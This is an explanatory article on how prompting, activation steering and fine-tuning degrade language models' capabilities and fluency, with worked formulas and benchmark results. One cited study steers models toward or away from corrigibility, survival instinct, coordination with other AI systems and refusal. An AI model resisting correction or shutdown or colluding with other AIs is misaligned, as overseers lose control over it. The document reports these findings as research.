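# Capability and fluency costs of steering, prompting and fine-tuning language models

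## Three ways to change a model's behavior and what each can damage

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Three methods can change its behavior after that. Prompting changes the text that the model reads, activation steering changes the internal values that it computes while it runs, and fine-tuning changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it computes those values. Each method can produce the desired behavior but make the model worse at something else, such as arithmetic, writing without repetition, or putting an answer in the format that the user asked for.

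A company that wants shorter, plainer answers from its assistant can write an instruction, push the model's internal values toward brevity, or train the model on brief answers. Anthropic chose an instruction when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a wordy model, in April 2026. The system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps at which the model runs a command or opens a file). According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had found no regression. After users complained of worse answers, the company removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. It withdrew the instruction four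 days after shipping it. Anthropic blames the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes" for the loss in coding quality, so the 3% drop isn't a clean measure of the harm done by asking for shorter answers.

### From prompt to next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 of them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it.

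That running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, where whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. So if an engineer adds a steering vector at layer 13, it is still there by default when layer 14 reads the stream.

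After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. An answer gets shorter when the token that ends it becomes likely sooner, and plainer when common words gain probability over rare ones. Every method of control has to work through these next-token probabilities, which also determine the next digit in a sum, so a method meant to change style can also damage arithmetic.

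### Where each method acts

Prompting adds tokens to the model's input. The company might put "Answer in at most three sentences, in everyday words" into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. The weights don't change, but the attention steps at every later position can use the added tokens' vectors. This control is indirect because it relies on the model having learned to follow instructions. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to phrasing and to the order of examples among prompting's weaknesses. The strength of a prompt also can't be set numerically, so it is hard to know in advance how much changing "short" to "very short" will affect the answers.

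Steering leaves the text alone and changes the residual stream. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation x at a token position with

$$x + \alpha v$$

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a number that the engineer sets. A positive α pushes toward brevity and a negative one toward length.

The commonest way to get v is to take a difference of means. The engineer collects N questions $p_i$ and gives each a short, plain answer $c_i^+$ and a long, ornate one $c_i^-$. The model reads both versions, the engineer records the residual stream at layer L for each, usually at the last token, and v is the average difference:

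$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^+) - a_L(p_i, c_i^-)\right]$$

Both versions contain the same question, so most of the topic information in their activations cancels out. The result is a dense steering vector, one with mostly nonzero entries. Other methods train v directly or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features.

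Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, turned this into a procedure that many later studies use as their baseline. Their pairs were multiple-choice questions identical except for the final answer letter, one matching the target behavior and the other its opposite. They averaged the differences between the activations at those letters and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had introduced the earlier method, Activation Addition, which took its vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of varied pairs to average out the noise of any one of them. To choose the layer, they tested every layer with α at 1 and −1, and found the largest effects around layer 13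 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

The effect of a given α depends on the layer. The residual stream generally grows from layer to layer, roughly exponentially, so adding the same vector at the same α makes a much larger relative change in an early layer than in a late one. Strengths are therefore comparable across layers only when measured relative to the size of x.

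The average includes every systematic difference between the two sets of answers, wanted or not, which helps explain the damage. If the people who wrote the short answers also left out caveats and intermediate steps, adding v pushes the model toward leaving those out too. The recipe also includes no check of whether a model with v added still writes well.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. The company can collect questions with brief answers and train the model to give the tokens of those answers higher probability. It can also have people or another model rate answers, then train the model to favor the higher-rated ones. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small low-rank addition to them.

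These three methods have more in common than their names suggest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write steering and weight changes as one formula for a linear step inside the network, with input h, weights W and a constant term b:

$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Steering changes only b, so it adds the same vector whatever h is. LoRA and fine-tuning change W, so what they add, ΔW·h, depends on the input. In principle, training can therefore find a change that shortens chatty answers but barely affects a proof, which a constant vector cannot do at the point where it enters the stream. Prompting may also be a change of this kind. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) cites research that interprets learning from examples in the prompt as an implicit weight update of about the simplest possible kind. The three methods are grouped here by where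 the engineer intervenes.

### The kinds of cost

A cost is a loss relative to the uncontrolled model on the same prompts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, define it, for any measure M on which higher is better, as

$$\Delta M = M_{\text{uncontrolled}} - M_{\text{controlled}}$$

so a positive number is damage, and a negative one means that the intervention happened to help. The choice of measure decides a great deal, because an intervention can leave one ability intact and wreck another.

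Knowledge and reasoning accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that the model gets right. Fluency is whether the text is grammatical, natural and free of needless repetition, and coherence is whether the parts of a response make sense together. Xu and colleagues give a made-up restaurant review that is neither fluent nor coherent: "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". Instruction following is whether the response does what the user asked, including checkable demands such as length or format. Studies often substitute a weaker measure, instruction relevance, which is only whether the response addresses the topic. For example, if a user wants three bullet points on what causes tides and the newly terse assistant writes one good sentence about the moon, the response is fluent, coherent and relevant but doesn't follow the instruction.

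For fluency and relevance, Yang and colleagues have another language model grade each response 0, 1 or 2. They also track safety-related side effects, such as changes in social bias and in how easily users can talk the model into harmful answers. For capabilities, six benchmarks come up again and again:

- MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes as ranging from elementary to professional level.
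- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced, tests multi-step reasoning with 8,500 grade-school word problems.
- MATH tests harder mathematical reasoning with problems from competitions.
- IFEval tests instruction following with demands that a program can check, such as a word count or a required format.
- AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness on open-ended instructions, with a language model as judge, though steering studies often borrow only its instructions and apply their own scoring.
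- MT-Bench tests conversation with two-turn questions, and again a language model grades the answers.

A multiple-choice benchmark like MMLU can miss a loss of fluency, because a model may pick the right letter yet be unable to write a decent paragraph. Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar when they steered Llama 2 13B Chat at strengths of 1 and −1 and found no significant effect on MMLU. When they tried larger strengths on open-ended questions, both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse, so the team restricted the range of strengths.

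Their MMLU result is also less reassuring than it looks. They cut each question down to two options and recorded the average probability the model gave to the right one, so chance is 0.50. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Steered models scored from 0.57 to 0.65, depending on the behavior and whether its vector was added or subtracted. Subtracting the hallucination vector gave the lowest score, which removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Some of that drop may be noise, since the sample had 570 questions.

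Some of the capability loss may come from the behavior itself rather than the method used to produce it. Brevity is one example. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. If a model does part of its reasoning in the text it writes, any method that shortens the text will also cut the reasoning, so we can learn little from a low MATH score about whether a prompt, a vector or a training run was at fault. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of brevity requires comparing methods at the same degree of brevity.

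### Why the costs take different forms

Steering generally does more damage as its strength increases. Xu and colleagues measured utility, the probability that the model gives a valid answer to the task regardless of which way the answer leans, in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Utility was generally highest near zero strength and declined as they steered harder in either direction. They hypothesize that training confines activations to a limited region, and that a large enough αv moves x outside it, where the later layers no longer work reliably. They found similar curves when they scaled LoRA and other weight updates up and down. Anyone steering a model has to choose a strength, though, while the scale of a weight update is rarely adjusted in fine-tuning.

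Contrastive activation addition also adds the same αv whether the token is a digit in the middle of a calculation or part of an opening pleasantry. Panickssery and colleagues think that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might produce a larger effect for the same damage. The effect varies between prompts too. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites findings that steering barely changes the response to some inputs and shifts others in the wrong direction. An engineer who raises α until the least responsive prompts change will steer the rest more strongly than necessary.

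Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, but the clipped answers from earlier turns stay in the text the model reads and may still act as examples of how to reply.

An instruction in a prompt can do harm for as long as it stays in the model's context, because it applies to every request, including those it doesn't suit. A word limit that suits a question about opening hours also applies when the user needs a subtle bug explained. The text should mostly stay fluent, because training prepared the model to continue from instructions. The harm is more likely to be missing detail, wrong answers, or user requests overridden by the standing instruction, all of which are harder to spot than garbled sentences. Deleting the instruction is easy and removes its direct effect.

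Fine-tuning has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Training rewards the model for actual text, so its answers to questions like those in the training set should be readable. But the same weights also hold its other abilities, such as French and algebra, and a training set of brief answers contains nothing that protects them. The loss of these earlier abilities is called forgetting. It affects every request, and there is no instruction to remove or strength setting to lower. Ostermann and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as prone to forgetting and hard to reverse, though theirs is a position paper that rates methods from the existing literature, and they call the ratings indicative. In practice, a company reverses full fine-tuning by returning to a saved copy of the old weights, which removes both the damage and the brevity. LoRA is in between. The company can unload the trained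 addition and recover the original model if it kept the two separate, but the addition affects every answer while it is loaded.

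## How to compare costs at the same amount of behavior change

A method that hardly changes a model's behavior usually hardly damages it either, so a table of costs at default settings tends to rank the weakest method first. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) includes a clear example, in which the goal was to make Gemma-2-2B-it obey formatting rules. With the rule in the prompt, the model obeyed 66.8% of the time, and a judge model gave its answers an average coherence grade of 88.6 out of 100. With a trained steering vector added at one layer instead, at a fixed strength of 1, the model obeyed only 10.7% of the time, and its coherence grade was 94.5. The vector did no harm because it hardly changed the model's behavior: with neither the rule nor the vector, the model satisfied the rules 10.6% of the time, with a coherence grade of 94.3.

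*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction-tuned models it tested stayed fluent under steering, and that their text was mostly indistinguishable from what they wrote without it. To compare methods fairly, we have to hold the amount of behavior change fixed and then measure how much capability and fluency the model loses under each method.

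### Operating points and the Pareto frontier

An operating point is one setting of a method, together with the behavior change and cost it produces. For steering, the setting is a vector, a layer and a strength. For prompting, it is the exact wording, and for fine-tuning, it is the trained weights. One operating point dominates another if it produces at least as much behavior change at no greater cost, and is better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point dominates.

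Here are three operating points with invented numbers:

| Setting | Behavior change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, weaker | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Steering, stronger | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Prompt | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The prompt dominates the weaker steering setting because it changes behavior more and degrades the model less. The stronger steering setting changes behavior more than the prompt does, so both are on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much change the user needs.

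A method can be undominated and still achieve little. Leaving the model unchanged produces no behavior change and no loss of capability or fluency, so it is also on the frontier unless some method changes behavior without any such loss. The statement "no steering method dominates prompting" leaves open whether prompting dominates steering. Yang and colleagues reach a conclusion of this kind using their evaluation suite, SteerScope, and also note that steering can produce large changes in behavior.

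### Matching by interpolation

The table has no steering result at a behavior change of 1.0, where the prompt is. We can estimate one by drawing a straight line between the two steering points. If they have behavior changes $b_1$ and $b_2$ and costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, the estimated cost at a level b between them is

$$c(b) = c_1 + \frac{b - b_1}{b_2 - b_1}\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

With the invented numbers this gives 0.05 + (0.2/0.4) × 0.10 = 0.10. The prompt costs 0.04, so it is cheaper at that level.

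The estimate of 0.10 assumes a straight line. If the cost of steering climbs slowly at first and steeply later, the real cost at 1.0 is lower. But as long as cost never falls as behavior change increases, steering must cost at least 0.05 at 1.0, which is still more than the prompt. If the prompt had cost 0.08, the shape of the curve would determine which method costs less, and it would be sensible to measure the steered model at a strength in between.

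Researchers can also fix the cost and compare behavior. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). They searched for steering strengths that put coherence just above and just below a target, then interpolated the trait score between them. They used two targets, a coherence of 80 and the coherence of the prompted answers. The choice of target can reverse the result. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prompt got a trait score of 71.6. One of their single-layer methods, which learns how strongly to steer each token, scored 83.3 at a coherence of 80 but only 60.9 at the prompt's coherence. The prompted answers were evidently more coherent than 80, so steering got its higher score at the first target with less coherent text.

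Even careful matching can go wrong, because behavior change doesn't always keep rising with strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 concepts that models must work into their answers. In the earlier layers tested, the concept became more prominent and then less so as steering strength increased, while relevance to the user's instruction only fell. Beyond the peak, a stronger setting changes behavior less and does more damage, so interpolation should use neighboring strengths below the peak.

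The other problem is that broken text can score well on the behavior itself. Macocco and colleagues measured how close a text's meaning was to a target concept by comparing numerical representations of the two. A sensible description of the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A scored 0.54, while "carrots are carrot" repeated six times scored 0.60. If a study matched methods on this score alone, the gibberish would rank as slightly more successful, and only the cost measure could reveal the difference.

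### Giving prompts and fine-tuning a strength dial

Steering is the easiest method to match because its strength is a number. But a dial only has to produce several operating points that someone can measure. For a prompt, the dial can be the wording:

- "Mention gardening if it fits naturally."
- "Mention gardening in your answer."
- "Bring every paragraph back to gardening."

The engineer can also vary the number of examples in the prompt. It doesn't matter if the wordings rank in an unexpected order, since the comparison uses the behavior change each one produced.

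For fine-tuning, the engineer can save the weights every few training steps and test each saved copy. Scaling the whole weight change, as Xu and colleagues did, gives finer control. Multiplying the change by 0 gives the original model, multiplying it by 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and multiplying it by a number in between gives an intermediate model.

Most studies don't compare costs at the same amount of behavior change. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and kept the best one for each concept, but tested prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning at one setting each. SteerScope also tests those three at one setting each and most steering methods at 14. Ostermann and colleagues point out that comparisons with fine-tuning are scarce.

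Choosing the best of 14 results rewards luck if the same data are used for choosing and scoring. Wu and colleagues guarded against that by choosing the steering strength on half of the instructions and scoring on the other half. Even so, they tuned steering to each concept but did not tune the fine-tuning methods in the same way. Prompting still scored highest, so steering's extra tuning can't explain prompting's lead. I'd be more careful with a narrow lead, such as that of their trained steering method, ReFT-r1, which scored 0.630 against LoRA's 0.602 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

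Testing a method at a single setting also doesn't show how its cost changes with strength. If a fine-tuned model shows a large behavior change and a large cost, half as much training might have kept most of the change and avoided most of the cost. One training run per concept isn't enough to check this, so the result applies to that training recipe and not to fine-tuning in general. Steering studies can have the same problem if they vary only strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also varied how long the steering lasted, and found that steering only the start of a response, sometimes a single token, often gave a better frontier than steering all of it.

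### Scores that combine behavior and cost

Many studies avoid matching by folding everything into one number. Wu and colleagues combined a judge model's 0-to-2 grades for instruction relevance (I) and fluency (F) with a third for how well the answer brought in the concept (C). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. The score penalizes one bad grade more heavily than an ordinary average would, but it treats the three grades as interchangeable. Suppose the concept is gardening and the user wants help with a tax form. An answer graded (2, 1, 2) is fluent and full of gardening but only touches on taxes. One graded (1, 2, 2) is a good tax answer with a passing reference to gardening, and one graded (2, 2, 1) covers both subjects in clumsy sentences. All three score 3/(0.5 + 0.5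 + 1) = 1.5, even though the (1, 2, 2) answer has a weak behavior change and no loss of relevance or fluency, while the other two have the full behavior change but lost some relevance or fluency.

Because a zero on any part makes the overall score 0, an uncontrolled model that writes a perfect tax answer but never mentions gardening gets (0, 2, 2) and an overall score of 0, the same as gibberish. A low overall score is therefore not evidence of damage.

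Two methods with the same average grades can have different overall scores, because the judge's grades are combined for each answer before averaging. For example, one method might get (1, 2, 2) on every prompt, while another gets (2, 2, 2) on half of the prompts and (0, 2, 2) on the rest. Their average grades are identical, but the first method scores 1.5 overall and the second scores 1.0. To see why the scores differ, a reader needs the separate grades and some idea of how they vary between prompts.

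On the Gemma-2-2B part of AxBench, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that steers every layer scored 0.871 overall, against 0.731 for prompting. When they broke the score down, they found that the improvement came from stronger expression of the concept, while the answers had become noticeably less relevant.

A combined cost score can mislead in a similar way. Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects with equal weight, each scaled from 0 to 1. A method that took one measure from perfect to zero without affecting the other ten would score 0.09, and so would a method that lost 0.09 on every measure. To test how much the equal weights mattered to their conclusion, they drew a million random sets of weights and looked for settings with both more behavior change and a lower combined cost than their main prompt. They found such settings in under 0.2% of draws when all weightings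 were equally likely, and in up to 11% when most of the weight fell on a few measures. For someone who cares mainly about arithmetic, the arithmetic result is more useful than the combined score.

### Why perplexity is a poor measure of fluency

Judge models are expensive to run, so steering studies often use perplexity as a cheap substitute for graded fluency. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

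$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Garbled text should be surprising and get a high value.

Macocco and colleagues compared perplexity with fluency for 48 combinations of a model and an intervention, averaging both measures over many generated texts. One model computed perplexity, and a larger one graded fluency from 0 to 2. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0, so a combination's perplexity rank did not help predict its fluency rank.

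Repetition explains much of this. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, so further copies lower the text's perplexity. The repeated "carrots are carrot" text had a perplexity of 4.29, the lowest of the study's five listed examples. The highest was 50.31, for the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" The question is short, so the model has little context to predict from, and carrots don't usually have a sound. Fine-tuned models in the study also tended to write ornate, unusual sentences, which raised perplexity without making the text less fluent. Perplexity therefore underrated how bad steering's typical failure was and penalized fine-tuning for its typical style, which biased the comparison in favor of steering.

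The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with graded fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The carrot repetition has 3 different words out of 18, a ratio of 0.17, and the question has 6 out of 7, a ratio of 0.86.

The ratio works well in these experiments because the damage was largely repetition. Macocco and colleagues warn that it may miss subtler harm from better methods. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph would ruin it but leave the ratio unchanged. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio is comparable only between texts of similar length.

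### Why multiple-choice accuracy can miss damaged text

Many multiple-choice tests are scored without having the model generate any text. The software gives the model a question with options A to D, compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token, and marks the answer correct if the right letter has the highest. That letter's probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.02 without changing the score, as long as the other three letters were below 0.02. The remaining probability might have moved to tokens that would begin nonsense, but the score wouldn't reflect this.

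The test also covers a single step, whereas errors in generated text can build up. Suppose, as an invented example, that an intervention gives each token an independent 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the solution. A one-token answer would contain no such error 99.5% of the time, but for a 200-token solution this would fall to 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at strengths chosen to limit losses on MMLU and two similar benchmarks. All three were scored from the probabilities of given answers. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solution, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. This estimate is rough because each test used only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 settings showed a statistically clear drop. The difference in format may not explain the whole gap, since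 GSM8K also tests a different ability. When Raj had the models write freely, some steered responses from Llama 3.1 8B were still running at 4,096 tokens. Format more clearly explains why the benchmarks would miss this problem, since a test scored from one set of answer probabilities cannot detect a failure to stop.

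## How stronger steering degrades text and capabilities

Before every attention and feedforward step, and again before computing the final token scores, a transformer normalizes each token's residual stream vector to a standard length. This keeps the values in the range the layers were trained on. Because the length is fixed, a stronger steering vector shrinks the part of the normalized vector that carries everything else the model has computed about the text.

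### How an added vector crowds out the original content

The relevant quantity is relative strength, η, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual state at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}$$

Raj defines η as the length of αv divided by r, the average length of the state over unsteered tokens. If αv has length 10 and r is 50, η is 0.2. At an earlier layer where r is only 10, the same αv gives an η of 1.

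Suppose that v is orthogonal to the state, meaning that the two have no direction in common. By Pythagoras, the steered state has length r√(1 + η²). Normalization divides by this length instead of by r, so the original content keeps only 1/√(1 + η²) of the size it would have had:

| η | Original content after normalization | Steering vector after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
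| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

(The two numbers in a row are lengths at right angles, so their squares add up to 1.)

On this account, a weak vector does little damage, since the original content loses only 2% of its size at η = 0.2. Suppose we steer just before the model computes its final token scores, at a point in a sum where the correct digit's score is 5 higher than a wrong digit's. Without steering, the correct digit is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the wrong one. The final step is linear, so the lead shrinks in proportion to the original content. The odds fall to 135 to 1 at η = 0.2, 34 to 1 at η = 1, and 5 to 1 at η = 3. These figures exclude whatever the steering vector adds to either digit's score.

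This calculation is idealized, because real steering vectors aren't exactly orthogonal to the state, and normalization layers usually also multiply each entry by a learned number. The stream also keeps growing after the layer where the vector is added, so the vector's share shrinks with depth unless later layers amplify it. Attention in later layers uses the altered states to set how much weight each earlier token gets and what to copy from it, so a change at one token spreads to later ones.

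What happens at extreme strengths doesn't depend on the details. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered model's token scores as

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^{\top}$$

where h is the residual state at the steered layer, LN is normalization, W converts the final state into token scores, and R(α) collects what the later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalized input, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, while αv grows without limit. If the engineer steers every position, the scores therefore approach LN(v)Wᵀ. The prompt no longer appears in that expression. A model steered this hard gives the same next-token probabilities after a question about tides as after a request for Python code.

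### What theory predicts between mild and extreme strengths

For the range in between, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a much simpler model. It has no stack of layers, only one learned vector per context and a linear step that turns it into token scores. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts and assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly. With a difference-of-means vector, steering then multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

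$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

M(z) is the average log probability of token z after the positive examples used to build the vector, minus its average after the negative ones. It is high for tokens typical of the target concept.

Here is an invented case with three possible next tokens, steered toward joy:

| Token | M | Probability at α = 0 | at α = 2 | at α = 5 |
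|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | under 0.01 |
| "glad" | 1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 0.10 to 0.57 to more than 0.99. In the theory, the probability of the target concept always follows an S-shaped curve like this one, so by that measure stronger steering is always more successful. But the probability of "glad" rises and then falls, as it does for most tokens, and eventually all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M. That leaves almost none for "the", which the model needs to write a sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that steering works best before this collapse, at strengths where the model favors the concept but still has a choice of words. Token probabilities peak at different strengths in different contexts, so no single α is ideal for every prompt,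 and some newer methods adjust it as the model runs.

For overall damage, the theory uses cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Repetition can't distort it here as it does the perplexity of generated text, because the text comes from the training data and the measure records how well the steered model still predicts it. Near α = 0, the increase is

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

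where π_j is how often context j occurs and Var_j(M) is how much M varies among the tokens that could follow it. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest cross-entropy it can have, and the curve is flat at its lowest point.

So when steering is mild, the increase in cross-entropy grows with the square of the strength, but the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the strength. In the three-token example, α = 0.1 raises the probability of a joyful word from 0.100 to 0.110 and raises cross-entropy by 0.0006. Doubling α to 0.2 raises the probability to 0.122, about twice the gain, but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy to 0.0025. At α = 2, cross-entropy increases by 0.53. Someone who tests only small strengths could easily conclude that steering doesn't degrade the model's predictions.

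Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. This follows if the model is perfectly trained and we measure performance by cross-entropy on its own training data. A real model isn't at the exact minimum of that loss, and steering can raise a particular benchmark score.

Their experiments cover eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and twelve concepts such as joy, evil, medicine and coding. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at large strengths, as it should if the output stops depending on the prompt. They tested MMLU with the "evil" vector, and accuracy fell as they steered harder. They also had a judge model estimate concept probability from generated text. This probability mostly followed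 the S-shaped curve, with more exceptions for difficult concepts such as lying and when they steered early layers.

### What failing text looks like

With stronger steering, answers often become less relevant to the question first, as the falling relevance grades in AxBench showed. Normalization shrinks the prompt's content while the steering vector adds the same push at every token, so we should roughly expect answers to drift toward the target topic.

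Text can also stay grammatical and relevant but stop making sense as a whole. Raj gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, steered away from refusing requests. When asked how to avoid paying taxes, the model first said it couldn't provide information on that, then recommended deductions, tax-efficient investments and retirement accounts. Raj picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common this kind of failure is.

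At higher strengths, the vocabulary narrows. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues set α to 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" with the joy vector, and "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients" with the medical vector. Sometimes the most likely token was instead punctuation, such as a hyphen or a period, and the output neither expressed the concept nor formed a sentence.

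In the last stage, the model repeats itself. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that as vectors added to activations got stronger, they steered the model more successfully but fluency collapsed, for instance on a task of making answers sad. Methods that control a model through its attention kept more fluency but could lose relevance. The limit in the previous section suggests why adding vectors leads to loops. If every position has nearly the same next-token probabilities and the software always picks the most likely token, it picks the same token each time and never stops unless that token ends the answer.

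A judge that checks only for the concept will miss this degradation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues designed the judge in their main experiments to measure the concept's presence, not the text's quality, so it accepted any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. It also overestimated presence. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise in the curve. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

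### How much steering fits within a capability budget

An engineer might set a limit on how much steering may degrade a model, then steer as hard as that limit allows. Raj tested how well this works with contrastive activation addition on the instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B. Raj steered seven behaviors both up and down, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

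For each model and behavior, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect on the behavior, without looking at capabilities. The layers were 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen. He then tried strengths up to 2 in each direction and kept the one that changed the behavior most within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of lost accuracy. A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the limit on each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene). If no strength within the limit was useful, he left the model unsteered.

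Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behavior still shifted in the intended direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget.

| Budget | Combinations that used any steering | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
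| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rates exclude combinations for which the procedure selected no steering. Of all 56 combinations, only 16% ended with a setting that worked at the 1-point budget.

At that budget, 23 of the 24 steered settings still changed the behavior on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit. The 109 distinct settings across all budgets raised the probability of the intended answer in a two-way choice by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Survival varied a good deal by model. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings survived and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, survival ranged from 8 of 14 settings for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen.

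I don't think the 1-point result shows that most of these settings lower accuracy by more than a point, because a setting can fail that budget without any real loss. If steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse, the confidence interval still extends about 1.1 points on either side of the measured change. The setting then fails unless the steered model happens to score slightly higher than the unsteered one. Raj also warns that low survival at this budget may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. The 3-point budget leaves more room for noise, so it is the more informative test of whether the limit holds.

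#### What the controls establish

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so Raj checked whether the behavior change depended on the particular direction. For each of the 109 settings he tried three kinds of substitute, with 20 vectors of each kind:

- random vectors of the same length;
- vectors built from the same examples, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random;
- random vectors scaled to disturb next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did, as measured by KL divergence.

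The real vectors moved behavior by 0.124 on average. For the substitutes, the average in each model was between −0.011 and 0.014. The comparison with label-shuffled vectors was the least clear-cut. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled versions at only 53% of settings, perhaps because a random shuffle can leave a good part of the original direction in place.

These controls show that the benefit comes from the learned direction. Raj compared the substitutes on behavior but not on benchmark accuracy, so the controls don't show what causes the drop in accuracy. If random vectors of the same length lowered MMLU accuracy as much as the behavior vectors do, the damage would be a general effect of changing the activations. If they lowered it less, something in the behavior vectors themselves would be harmful.

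#### Losses outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on benchmarks the budget hadn't covered. GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63%, an increase of about 0.06 in cross-entropy.

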